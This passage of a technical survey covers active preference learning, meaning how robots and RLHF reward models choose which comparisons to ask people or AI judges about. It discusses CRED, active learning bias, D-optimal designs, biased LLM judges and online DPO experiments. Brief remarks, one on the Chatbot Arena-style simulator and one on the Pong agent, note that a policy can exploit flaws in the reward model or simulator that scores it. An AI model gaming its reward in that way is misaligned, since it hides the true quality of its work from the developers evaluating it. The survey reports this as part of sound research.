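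Other results suggest that the restriction is often mild. With enough directions, choosing them at random worked as well as extracting them from the warm-up, and sometimes better. A version with random directions and no warm-up data still beat the alternatives. Two hundred directions are ample for 60 yes/no answers, which provide at most one bit each. A designer who distrusts the warm-up can therefore use random directions. But these results don't show how eight misleading comparisons would affect the standard version, which takes both A and θ* from them.

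### Rival rewards in a redesigned room

The robot can only compare motions that its surroundings allow. If every route to a customer is paved, comparing routes cannot show how much the person dislikes driving over grass. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, introduced CRED, a method that chooses the surroundings as well as the motions.

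CRED draws many weight vectors from the current belief and keeps a few that differ strongly from each other. For each one, it computes the motion that would be best if those weights were right. It then picks the pair of motions with the highest expected information gain. An outer search repeats this procedure while varying the simulated surroundings, such as the surface of each road or the position of objects on a table. The person sees the most informative pair found, in the surroundings that produced it.

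*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with a baseline that computes the best motion for the average of the belief and varies it with random actions or noise. This baseline is close to a best-estimate rule with some forced exploration. In simulations, the baseline's accuracy, measured as the correlation between learned and true rewards, levelled off at around 0.6, and after about eight questions it had stopped producing informative pairs. CRED reached 0.998 in a lunar landing game, 0.979 in a tabletop task and 0.906 in a delivery task.

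This looks like lock-in, and random variation around the best guess didn't prevent it. Tung and colleagues attribute it to the fixed surroundings, which limited the features the robot could ask about. Even with redesigned surroundings, the best-guess method did worse than CRED or learned more slowly. Choosing surroundings at random was usually worse than searching for informative ones. The exception was the delivery task, where random motions in random surroundings did well, partly because those motions didn't have to reach the goal.

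Twenty-five people then answered six questions per task under each of three methods. CRED's median correlation was 0.97 in the tabletop task and 0.78 in the delivery task. Random motions in random surroundings gave 0.75 and 0.57, and the best-guess method gave 0.51 and 0.38. All these differences were significant except the one between CRED and random motions on the tabletop. As in the study by Merker and colleagues, the experimenters had told people what to prefer, which provided a true reward for comparison. The 2025 paper also states the assumption, shared by most of these methods, that the robot knows which features matter and has to learn only their weights.

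### When no weights are right

Every failure described so far began with a bad estimate or a bad set of questions, but the robot could usually represent the right reward. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) tested what happens when it can't. In their method for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, a person tries a setting, the device measures outcomes such as energy use, and the person says whether this trial was better than the previous one. The method must learn both how the settings affect the person's body and how the person values the outcomes. Park and Collins have so far tested it only on simulated people.

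The simulated people had curved reward functions, in which the value of one outcome could depend on another. A linear reward model stopped improving at an error rate above 10 percent when predicting which of two outcomes a person would prefer, even though the method chose informative trials. A *Gaussian process*, a flexible model that assumes only that similar outcomes have similar rewards, kept improving.

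The linear model was bound to stop improving, because no linear reward function matched these people's preferences. The Gaussian process also had an advantage, because Park and Collins had drawn the true rewards from a Gaussian process of the same type. But it did about as well with three other kinds of reward function, with an error of 6.4 to 7.7 percent after 1,000 comparisons, compared with 6.9 percent for the matching kind.

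Flexible reward models need many comparisons. With eight outcomes, the Gaussian process needed 958 random comparisons to reach 10 percent error, or 563 chosen by information gain. Park and Collins's rule, which also considers how a trial would improve later predictions near the person's point of indifference, needed 413. At two minutes per trial, that is still almost 14 hours. A less demanding test that left out close calls took only about 50 comparisons. With the largest number of outcomes tested, information gain needed more comparisons than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that it favored regions with so little data that the possible reward functions differed greatly.

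Choosing measurements by information gain can also do worse than choosing them at random, because it exaggerates the errors of a wrong model. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) studied this effect in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*. *Active learning bias* is the extra prediction error that remains, even with a lot of data, because the experimenter chose informative measurements instead of representative ones.

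Fitting a straight line shows how the problem arises, because the most informative measurements for a line are at the two ends of the range. Suppose the true curve is y = x² for x between 0 and 1. Measuring only at 0 and 1 gives the line y = x, which is right at both ends but too high everywhere between them. Its mean squared error is 1/30. Measuring evenly across the range gives the best-fitting line, y = x − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180. The "optimal" design therefore makes the error six times as large, and more data at the ends wouldn't reduce it or show that the line is wrong.

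Sloman and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated preferences. Each simulated person chose between no change and a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed *expected utility theory*, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability. When the simulated people followed that theory, the learner learned their preferences faster from questions chosen by information gain than from random questions, and ended up equally accurate with both. Other simulated people followed *cumulative prospect theory*, which describes real choices better, with settings that expected utility theory could not imitate. For them, the learner was systematically less accurate with information gain than with random questions. The bias tended to be larger when the assumed theory was further from the truth.

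### Remedies for a wrong model

Sloman and colleagues reduced the bias by assuming that the answers were noisier than they really were. In their curve-fitting experiments, multiplying the assumed noise by ten removed it. To find out why, they kept the questions chosen by the low-noise model and changed only the noise assumed in the analysis. The bias fell by almost as much, so the extra noise helped almost entirely by making the predictions less confident rather than by improving the questions. However, assuming more noise also makes the learner draw weaker conclusions when the model is right.

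*Generalised Bayesian inference* offers a more systematic way to be cautious. It replaces the likelihood in Bayes' rule with a loss function that measures how badly each w predicts the data:

new belief ∝ old belief × exp(−η × loss)

If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and η is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With η at one half, an answer that would multiply the odds by nine under Bayes' rule multiplies them by three. Other losses limit the influence of any single surprising answer. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses this form of updating to choose experiments. A cautious update leaves more possibilities open, so the robot keeps asking about things it would otherwise have treated as settled. But the robot still chooses between the same candidate rewards, so if none of them is right, a cautious update can only make it less confident in a wrong one.

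Random questions come from the situations in which the robot will have to make predictions, so they lead to the best approximation the model can offer there, though they don't enlarge the model either. Sloman and colleagues suggest testing the model, using more flexible models, and mixing some exploratory questions into an adaptive design.

### A wrong weight and a missing feature

Suppose a person likes a robot arm to move fast but dislikes it coming close to them. One unit of speed adds 1 to the reward and one unit of closeness subtracts 2. In the kitchen where the robot asks the person to compare motions, every faster motion also passes closer by the same amount, so the person is always more likely to choose the slower one.

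A robot whose model includes both speed and closeness can correct its weights even if they start out wrong. The kitchen comparisons leave it unsure which feature explains the person's choices. Comparing two equally fast motions at different distances would help to separate the two features, so that pair has a high expected information gain. If the kitchen doesn't allow such a pair, a method like CRED can search for a room that does.

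A robot with only speed in its model will conclude that the person dislikes speed. The answers fit that conclusion perfectly, and more of them only make the robot surer. In an empty room it will then move slowly for someone who wants it to hurry. The pair that would expose the mistake is again two equally fast motions at different distances. But in this robot's model those motions are identical, so their expected information gain is exactly zero and the rule will avoid them. (Volume removal would give them its top score, though only by accident, and the robot would learn nothing from the answer.)

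A designer can show such pairs on purpose. If two motions are tied under the model and the person picks the more distant one ten times out of ten, the model gave that result a probability of one in 1,024. The designer then knows that a feature is missing, although the robot can't tell which one from this result. Merker and colleagues mention related earlier work in which robots flag human input that none of their candidate rewards explains well.

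It is more efficient to put the feature in the model from the start. When Park and Collins removed outcomes that mattered to their simulated people, prediction error rose sharply, whereas adding outcomes that didn't matter increased it only modestly. They recommend keeping any feature that is moderately likely to matter, but advise against adding measurements indiscriminately, since each one makes a fixed number of questions less effective. The prior that Merker and colleagues use could reduce this loss of effectiveness, because it holds the weights of probably irrelevant features near zero. If the language model misclassifies a feature as irrelevant, the robot will be slow to ask about it, but enough answers can still move its weight away from zero.

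## Choosing comparisons to train a language model's reward model

Language-model developers collect comparisons much like the robot's, but far more of them. A person reads two answers to a prompt and says which is better, and the developers train a reward model, usually a neural network, on thousands of these choices. The language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Developers call this *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Generating another pair of answers costs almost nothing, but each label takes a person's time, and a pair of medical answers may need a doctor. Developers therefore have many more pairs than they can afford to label.

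### What one comparison is worth

Suppose again that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with unknown weights θ, and let d be the features of answer A minus those of answer B. The Bradley-Terry probability p that a person prefers A is then a logistic function of θ·d. If y is 1 when the person chooses A and 0 otherwise, the log-likelihood of one choice is

y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to θ simplifies to (y − p)d. The average of (y − p)² is p(1−p), so averaging the square of this derivative gives the same Fisher information as for the robot's comparisons:

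F = p(1−p) d dᵀ

A large d helps, but the more two answers differ, the easier it usually is to predict which one people will prefer.

With a single feature, such as a clarity score, the information is d²p(1−p), where d is the difference between the two answers' scores and p is the probability that a person prefers the clearer answer. It is largest when d is about 2.4/θ. At that difference, about 92 percent of people would prefer the clearer answer, so the best pair is not a close call. The developer needs to know θ to find such a pair.

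The table shows what happens if the true weight is 0.4 and the developer picks the pair that would be best for a guessed weight.

| Guessed weight | Difference in score | People who prefer the clearer answer | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 24 | 99.99% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 12 | 99% | 42% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 6 | 92% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 3 | 77% | 58% |
| 1.6 | 1.5 | 65% | 19% |

Guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, because it leads to pairs with nearly certain outcomes.

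A plug-in rule can also get stuck here. Even with ten comparisons at the ideal difference, there is a 42 percent chance that all ten people choose the clearer answer. The maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is then infinite, so the rule would show only equally clear answers and learn nothing more about θ, like the chemist who kept taking readings at time zero. A prior or a penalty on large weights prevents this by keeping the estimate finite, but an estimate that is much too large still makes the rule choose differences that are too small.

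With several features, two very different answers can still be nearly tied, like the robot's best pairs of motions. However, if θ·d is exactly zero, doubling every weight leaves p at one half, so an exact tie gives no information about the overall size of the weights. A developer needs that size to predict how many people will agree with a ranking, but not to rank the answers.

### Plugging in the latest reward model

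Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply the formula to neural networks. The last layer of their reward model computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives from the layer before. They treat those numbers as the features and the last layer's weights as θ. In each round, the latest reward model supplies a predicted probability p̂ for every candidate pair, and the rule chooses the batch of pairs that maximises

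det Σ p̂(1−p̂) d dᵀ

After the batch is labeled, the whole network is retrained. This method is a plug-in rule based on the D-criterion, but both p̂ and d depend on the labels so far, because retraining changes the earlier layers as well as the last one. A poor early network can therefore give wrong estimates of both how predictable a choice is and how much two answers differ.

Shen and Sun's team tested eight rules for choosing comparisons, including picking pairs at random, picking pairs with the closest predicted rewards, and pairing the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. The answers came from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The team used two datasets, one about helpful answers and one about harmless ones, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. An existing reward model, rather than people, labeled the comparisons. For 2,000 test prompts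 with 500 answers each, they measured how well the new reward model ranked the answers and how good its top choice was.

The D-criterion rule and a variant that also counts the information from earlier batches did best, and their results varied less than those of the other rules. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125 to 1,000 comparisons, and both rules improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. More frequent updates should help a plug-in rule because fewer choices then rest on an outdated guess, although the study did not separate the effects of better probabilities and better features.

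Frequent retraining needed little compute in this setup because the reward model was a small network that received its input from a fixed language model. Training it on 10,000 labels took a few minutes. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on this input being informative. The language model that wrote the answers also stayed the same throughout, whereas in practice it often changes during training.

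The experiments did not vary the quality of the first reward model, so they don't show how long a bad one would lead to poor choices of pairs. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), notes more generally that researchers have not fully studied how good these local approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

### Leaving the reward out of the design

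A developer can avoid the guess by dropping p(1−p) from the formula. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) chooses questions that maximise the determinant of Σ d dᵀ, which depends only on the features. The method covers questions in which people rank two or more answers. If the features are fixed, the developer can compute the whole design before collecting any labels and send out every question at once.

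They prove that the design that maximises the determinant of the information matrix also minimises the largest variance among the predicted reward differences, provided both are calculated without the p(1−p) factor. With k features, such a design needs at most k(k+1)/2 distinct questions. For 15 features that is 120 questions, however large the pool, and people answer some of them repeatedly.

This can be a large improvement on random choice. Suppose only one pair in a pool of 1,000 provides any information about a certain feature, and the other 999 all have the same feature difference. Random selection would use that one pair for one question in 1,000, while the design would use it for half the questions. In experiments on existing question-answering data, Mukherjee and colleagues report that the design led to fewer ranking errors than the methods they compared it with.

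The drawback is that the design doesn't distinguish an informative large difference from one that makes the choice obvious. In the clarity example, it always picks the pair with the largest difference in score. That is the best choice if no pair differs by more than 6 points, but if the pool includes a pair that differs by 20, the design is only 5 percent efficient. Shen and colleagues included a rule of this kind among their eight, and the versions with p̂(1−p̂) did better. However, their features came from the retrained network, so even the rule without p̂ depended on earlier labels.

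### A warm-up whose length depends on the answer

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that criteria like the D-criterion optimize the wrong quantity. A reward model mainly has to predict which answer in each pair people prefer, and it can do that without estimating every weight precisely. If the estimated reward difference for a pair is 3, give or take 2, the preferred answer is already clear. If it is 0.1, give or take 0.3, the preferred answer is still in doubt, even though the estimate is much more precise.

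They first work out the ideal allocation for someone who already knows the true reward. Let mᵢ = θ·dᵢ be the true reward difference for pair i, and let λᵢ be the share of labels it gets. The ideal shares minimise the largest value, over all pairs, of

√( dᵢᵀ F(λ)⁻¹ dᵢ ) / |mᵢ|

where F(λ) is the average information per label. The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the estimated reward difference, so the allocation concentrates on pairs whose difference is small compared with its error. If each pair tested a separate feature, a pair with a true difference of 0.1 would get about 79 times as many labels as one with a difference of 1. The true reward enters the formula through both mᵢ and the weights p(1−p) in F.

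Their algorithm begins with a warm-up that chooses pairs using only the features. It then runs a series of elimination rounds. In each round, it uses the previous estimate of θ to allocate the labels and computes a new estimate from that round's labels alone. It then removes every pair whose estimated reward difference is above a cut-off, since the winner of that pair is now clear. The cut-off starts at 1 and halves each round, so later rounds concentrate on the pairs with the smallest differences. If the smallest true difference is 0.05, seven rounds are enough with high probability.

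When no pairs are left, people label every comparison from the elimination rounds again, and the final reward model uses only these new labels. This doubles the number of labels the rounds require. Zhao and Jun need the second set because their error bound assumes that the choice of comparisons doesn't depend on the labels used for the estimate. During the elimination rounds, earlier labels decide which comparisons come next, so the original labels don't meet this assumption. The new labels are collected after the list of comparisons is complete, so they cannot influence it.

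The warm-up also has to be long enough for the first estimate to be trustworthy. Its length is proportional to 1/κ, where κ is the smallest value of p(1−p) for any pair in the pool, calculated at the true reward. If the largest true reward difference is B, then

1/κ = e^B + 2 + e^(−B)

Zhao and Jun state that the developer must supply a lower bound on κ. The developer needs this guess to determine when to stop the warm-up, but not to choose its pairs.

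| Largest reward difference (logits) | People who prefer the better answer in that pair | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | about 10 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 150 |
| 8 | 99.97% | about 3,000 |

If the largest difference is really 5, a developer who assumes it is 2 will stop after a sixteenth of the labels that the proof requires, while one who assumes 8 will collect 20 times as many as it requires. Because κ is a minimum over the whole pool, one very lopsided pair can lengthen the warm-up for all the others. Removing such pairs beforehand would help, but recognising them requires some knowledge of the reward.

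The constants in the formula are also large. In one of their simulations, Zhao and Jun used 100 pairs, 15 features and reward differences of at most 1. With a 5 percent allowance for error, the formula requires about six million warm-up labels. They used 75, in what they call a practical version of the algorithm.

They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any method with the same guarantee needs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in their algorithm's label count, which excludes the warm-up, is at most 1/(8κ) times that bound. This factor is 1.2 if the largest difference is 2, 19 if it is 5, and about 370 if it is 8.

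### A greedy rule with no warm-up

Zhao and Jun's other method needs neither κ nor a separate warm-up. For each pair, it calculates an interval around the estimated reward difference and picks the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the interval − size of the estimated difference

This is how much the interval would have to shrink to exclude zero and identify the winner. The table compares three hypothetical pairs.

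| Pair | Estimated difference | Half-width | Half-width minus difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.2 | −0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The greedy rule picks B. Choosing the widest interval would select A, although its winner is already clear, and choosing the closest call would select C, although the estimate for B is much less certain.

Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule needs fewer labels than the widest-interval rule in a simple case. Each of k pairs tests a separate feature, and every reward difference is 1 except one, which is a small ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the widest-interval rule needs k/ε² labels because it keeps testing every pair until it has settled the hardest one. The greedy rule needs k + 1/ε². With 15 pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 1,500 and 115.

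The greedy rule still depends on a guess, because the theoretical width uses p(1−p) at the true reward and the developer has to substitute the current estimate. The error bound behind the intervals also assumes a fixed list of comparisons, but a greedy rule chooses each one in response to earlier labels. If an early interval wrongly excludes zero, the rule may neglect that pair for a long time.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, using fixed features from a small language model. They updated the estimate after every 50 labels and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. Choosing the pairs with predicted preferences closest to even started slowly but eventually did about as well. A D-criterion rule started well and then stopped improving.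 Zhao and Jun attribute this to the rule not using the labels, but their definition weights each pair by p̂(1−p̂), where p̂ is estimated from the labels.

They also had each reward model choose the best of eight answers to 1,000 new prompts, and scored the choices with two larger reward models. The greedy rule beat all five alternatives at three labelling budgets. Its lead over the D-criterion was relatively small, and some confidence intervals in these comparisons included no difference.

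They tested the elimination algorithm only on simulated preferences, in the version with 75 warm-up labels. That version reused all its labels instead of collecting fresh ones at the end, so the proof doesn't cover it. By a measure based on estimated errors, it had settled the winner in more pairs than any alternative after about 10,000 labels and again after 20,000. The rule of choosing the closest calls did much worse than every other method. The 40 hardest pairs all differed in nearly the same way, so that rule used its labels on them and learned little about the features that mattered for the other 60.

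### When an AI judge provides the labels

A developer can also choose who or what labels each pair. The cheapest option is often another language model, which researchers call an *AI judge*, but its choices may differ systematically from people's, for instance by favouring longer answers.

Checking the judge against people beforehand doesn't remove the problem, because choosing informative pairs changes which of its errors matter. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which people are evenly split on every pair but the judge picks the first answer 60 percent of the time. There are three kinds of pairs, with feature differences of 3, 2 and −1. If these make up 10, 20 and 70 percent of the pairs, the average difference is zero, and the judge's bias doesn't shift the feature's estimated weight. If a design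 uses the three kinds equally, the average difference is 1.33, and the bias makes people seem to value the feature.

Du and colleagues therefore estimate the bias along with the reward. Human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with weights θ. For the judge, the log-odds of choosing the first answer are

θ·d + a·w

where w describes how the pair differs in ways that affect the judge's bias, such as length, and a is an unknown list of weights. Let A be the information about θ from all the labels if a were known, D the information about a, and C the part of the information matrix that links the two. Once a has to be estimated as well, the information left about θ is

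A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

If w is the same as d, we can learn only the sum θ + a from the judge's labels, so even a million of them would add nothing to what we learn about θ from the human labels.

The proposed design chooses pairs to maximise the precision that remains after this subtraction, giving more weight to the errors that would most affect the language model's behaviour. In one example, the first kind of pair has d = 4 and w = 2, and the second has d = 2 and w = −4. A design that ignores the subtraction gives the judge only pairs of the first kind, because they have the larger d. Their labels reveal 4θ + 2a but can't separate θ from a. The proposed design gives a third of the labels to pairs of the second kind. With equal numbers of human and judge labels, the expected loss is about 2.1 times as large under the design that ignores the subtraction as under the proposed design.

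All these quantities depend on p, and therefore on θ and a. Du and colleagues calculate them from a fit to earlier human and judge feedback, which makes this a locally optimal design and the second stage of a two-stage experiment. They choose every pair before any new labels arrive, so they can't use those labels to correct the choice. The optimisation was almost exact in their experiments, but they point out that an accurate solution for the fitted values may not be a good design for the true ones.

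They tested the design on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. They used 17 AI judges and 15 combinations of budgets, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, and repeated each test on 15 random divisions of the data. The main measure was *regret*, roughly how much reward a language model would lose if developers trained it on the estimated reward instead of the human one.

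| How the pairs were chosen | Regret (thousandths) | Held-out human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Closest calls | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Unadjusted design | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-criterion | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.27% |

The adjusted design had 29.1 percent less regret than the unadjusted one, which used the same bias model, budgets and final estimator. Its advantage tended to be larger for judges whose bias was harder to separate from the human reward. With 1,024 judge labels and at least 256 human labels, the D-criterion had slightly less regret, but the difference was within the margin of error.

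Choosing the comparisons that looked closest to a tie was worse than collecting no labels. This may be partly because exact ties carry no information about the overall size of the weights, and this measure of regret depends on that size. Which comparisons looked closest also depended on a starting fit to only 128 comparisons.

The differences in accuracy were much smaller. The reward model trained with the adjusted design correctly predicted 0.06 percentage points more of the human choices than the one trained with the unadjusted design, and its advantage over random selection was within the margin of error. The regret figures are also indirect. Nobody knows the true human reward, so Du and colleagues used a reward fitted to other human comparisons from the same website.

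### Learning the judge's bias first

The adjusted design requires knowing which differences between answers affect the judge's bias. In another simulation by Du and colleagues, when the model had no bias term, the formula predicted a loss of 0.39 (after multiplying by the number of judge labels), but the actual loss was 27.6. With the right bias term, the formula predicted 0.69 and the actual loss was 0.70. Leaving out the bias term therefore made the experiment look more precise while making its actual loss much larger.

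In practice, developers have to learn the bias features w from earlier pairs that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose there are m such pairs and n new judge labels. Du and colleagues show that the expected loss is approximately

Φ/n + C/m

The first term is the loss if w were known exactly, and the second is the added loss from errors in learning w. Here C is a number, not the matrix above. Both Φ and C depend on the design. The adjusted design minimizes Φ, but its C can be larger than the unadjusted design's.

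They tested this with 960 human and 960 judge labels, again multiplying the loss by the number of judge labels. If w is known exactly, the loss is 0.43 for the adjusted design and 1.14 for the unadjusted one. The table shows the difference between these two losses when w has to be learned.

| Earlier pairs labelled by both | Adjusted minus unadjusted loss |
|---|---|
| 240 | +1.59 |
| 480 | +0.77 |
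| 960 | −0.04 |
| 1,920 | −0.45 |

With 240 or 480 earlier pairs, the adjusted design does worse, although it is better in theory. It uses w to decide which pairs can separate the reward from the bias, so errors in w can make it choose the wrong pairs. With 960 earlier pairs there is no clear difference, and with 1,920 the adjusted design does better.

The Chatbot Arena test had 8,575 earlier comparisons for learning the features, at least eight times the number of new judge labels, so it provides little evidence about how the design performs when earlier comparisons are scarce. A developer who has just switched to a new judge and has only a few hundred pairs labelled by both the judge and people may do better with the unadjusted design.

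## Collecting preferences while the language model is learning

The experiments above kept the language model fixed while the reward model learned. Developers often train the two in a loop instead. They use the reward model's scores to train the language model, which then writes the answers for the next round of comparisons. An early error in the reward model can therefore affect both the answers the language model writes and the pairs a selection rule chooses from them.

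### How an error can hide the evidence against it

Suppose a language model answers vague questions directly 90 percent of the time and asks what the person means the other 10 percent. People prefer being asked, but a few unlucky comparisons lead the reward model to score asking 2 points lower than answering directly. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the version they started from. Under the standard penalty, the best probability for each answer a is

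π(a) ∝ π₀(a) e^(ηR(a))

where π₀(a) is its probability under the reference model, R(a) is its estimated reward, and η is larger when the penalty is weaker.

If η is 2, the odds of asking fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, and the model asks 0.2 percent of the time. We can learn which kind of answer people prefer only from a mixed pair, with one answer of each kind. If the model writes two answers to a question, the chance of a mixed pair has fallen from 18 to 0.4 percent. A good selection rule would choose a mixed pair if one existed, but it can't choose an answer the model didn't write.

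The penalty preserves some variety in the language model's answers. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that if estimated rewards stay between −B and B and the reference model stays fixed, no answer's probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2ηB). The language model's randomness therefore forces some exploration. Kang proves that the reward model eventually ranks the best answer first and that the total loss from its earlier mistakes stays bounded. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and that the best answer always leads by some minimum margin. The result doesn't extend to answers that the reference model never writes.

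Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a related guarantee for a method that takes one answer from the current model and the other from the reference model. In the example, this would raise the chance of a mixed pair from 0.4 percent to 10 percent. But for rewards between 0 and 1, their bound on the total loss contains a factor of e^η, which is about 2.7 when η is 1 and about 22,000 when η is 10, so the theorem allows extremely slow correction when the penalty is weak.

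### Early experiments with disagreement

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the same kind of loop to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. People compared video clips one or two seconds long. The researchers trained three reward models on different random resamples of the comparisons and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most. They called this method a crude approximation and found that in some tasks it did worse than choosing clips at random.

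Collecting comparisons throughout training was important. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model for a while before the program began learning from it, to reduce the risk of "irreversibly learning a bad policy".

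The size of the first batch affects how useful disagreement is. In a simulated running task, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports that choosing comparisons by disagreement beat random choice by the most when the reward models started with 50 comparisons. The advantage was smaller with 25, probably too few to estimate disagreement, and with 100, probably enough to learn a good reward without careful selection. In control experiments, *LEMUR* (2026) found that choosing the most uncertain comparisons gave only a modest gain and that showing more behaviour in each comparison mattered considerably more.

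### A test in which random pairs did as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The language model supplies an implicit reward for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the reference model.

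Their active rule first keeps the prompts for which the language model's answers are least predictable, as measured by entropy, and then picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference, or margin, in implicit reward. Neither step directly measures uncertainty about what people prefer. A request for a poem has many possible answers, so its entropy is high even if the reward model can already judge poems well. A large margin means that the current model makes a confident prediction about the pair, so the label will either confirm that prediction or reveal a large error.

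Oh and colleagues compared this rule with choosing pairs at random on four language models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, using prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The main measure was the win rate, or how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. They also measured accuracy on standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model's general abilities.

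The active rule gave no consistent advantage. With the 7-billion-parameter model and the GPT-5 judges, random pairs gave win rates of 53 to 58 percent and the active rule gave 49 to 52 percent. In other combinations the two were about equal, or the active rule had a lower win rate but slightly better benchmark accuracy. A cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds with random pairs. Oh and colleagues suggest that answers from a well-pretrained model are already varied and informative enough for random pairs to work well.

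The exception they highlight is Gemma-2B, a small model that sometimes collapsed during harmlessness training. With random pairs, its average benchmark accuracy fell by 10 points under one judge and 12 under another, but it hardly changed with the active rule. Each average covers three runs, and the spread in the 10-point case is consistent with one run collapsing badly and the other two staying healthy.

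The active rule didn't always prevent collapse. When Llama-3.2-3B learned instruction following from the weakest judge, average accuracy fell by 9 points with the active rule and rose by 1 point with random pairs. Across all 27 combinations of model, judge and task, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six with random pairs and in three with the active rule. The active rule may have a real stabilising effect, but a few unlucky runs could also explain the difference.

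### Choosing pairs by the disagreement of 100 reward heads

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result from Google DeepMind. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and a reward model with 100 additional *heads*, small networks that each turn the main network's output into a reward. The heads start with different random weights, and training brings their predictions together where the comparisons provide enough evidence. Their remaining disagreement is therefore a rough measure of what the reward model hasn't learned.

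The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt. The active rule picks the pair whose predicted choice probabilities vary most across the heads. Like expected information gain, this variance is zero when every head predicts 50 percent. It is large when half the heads predict 10 percent and half predict 90, because a label will then show which heads are wrong.

In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and choosing between them would give the reward model almost no information. The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral."

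A larger pool of answers also helps when one kind has become rare. In the example of vague questions, a pool of 16 answers includes both kinds about 3 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent for two random answers. If the heads still disagree about asking, the rule can choose a mixed pair almost every time the pool contains one.

With this method, fewer than 20,000 labels gave the same win rate as 200,000 labels under *offline* training, in which all the answers come from the starting model. This tenfold reduction comes from both exploration and continuous updating, since the active method updates both models after every 64 comparisons. An *online* baseline updates just as often and also writes 16 answers, but picks two of them at random for comparison. It did much better than offline training, so continuous updating accounts for part of the reduction. The active method did better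 still, which is the evidence that exploration also helps.

Continuous updating needed a change to the training rule to work this well. In earlier versions, the win rate rose for a while and then fell sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every learning signal, which made the model slightly more likely to repeat its own answers.

Extrapolating from fitted curves, they also project that their method could match offline training on a billion labels with a million, a thousandth as many. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison for each, so the billion-label figure is 5,000 times the size of the offline data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had learned from human feedback, simulated the choices with some random variation. The same simulator also calculated the win rates, so an answer that exploited one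 of its flaws would have counted as an improvement.

### Why both results can hold

The two studies tested very different forms of active selection.

| | Entropy-and-margin test | Reward-head test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Four, about 2 to 7 billion parameters | One, 9 billion parameters |
| Labels per run | About 10,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| Separate reward model | No | Yes |
| Basis for selection | Unpredictable answers and large reward differences | Disagreement among 100 reward heads |
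| What the rule chooses | Prompts and pairs | One pair for every prompt |
| Main comparison | Random pairs with the same updating | Offline training |

The last row explains much of the apparent conflict. Oh and colleagues asked how much selection adds when a model already learns from fresh answers, while the tenfold figure also includes the benefit of the fresh answers themselves. The number of labels may also matter, because the saving Asghari and colleagues found grew as labels accumulated.

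Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, provide evidence that how uncertainty is measured also matters. They used DPO on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, much like Oh and colleagues, but added an ensemble of reward models. The language model generates 20 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picks the one it scores highest. Prompts with scattered picks go to the labeller. The ensemble labels most of the others, and the language model is trained on both sets of labels.

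As a control, they sent the labeller the same share of prompts, chosen at random. On the 1-billion-parameter model, choosing prompts by disagreement gave a higher average win rate at every label count the two versions had in common, and did better overall in each of three paired runs. So active selection can help even when the model is small and trained with DPO. However, the labeller was a reward model whose answers had no random errors, which makes disagreement easier to resolve than it would be with human labellers.

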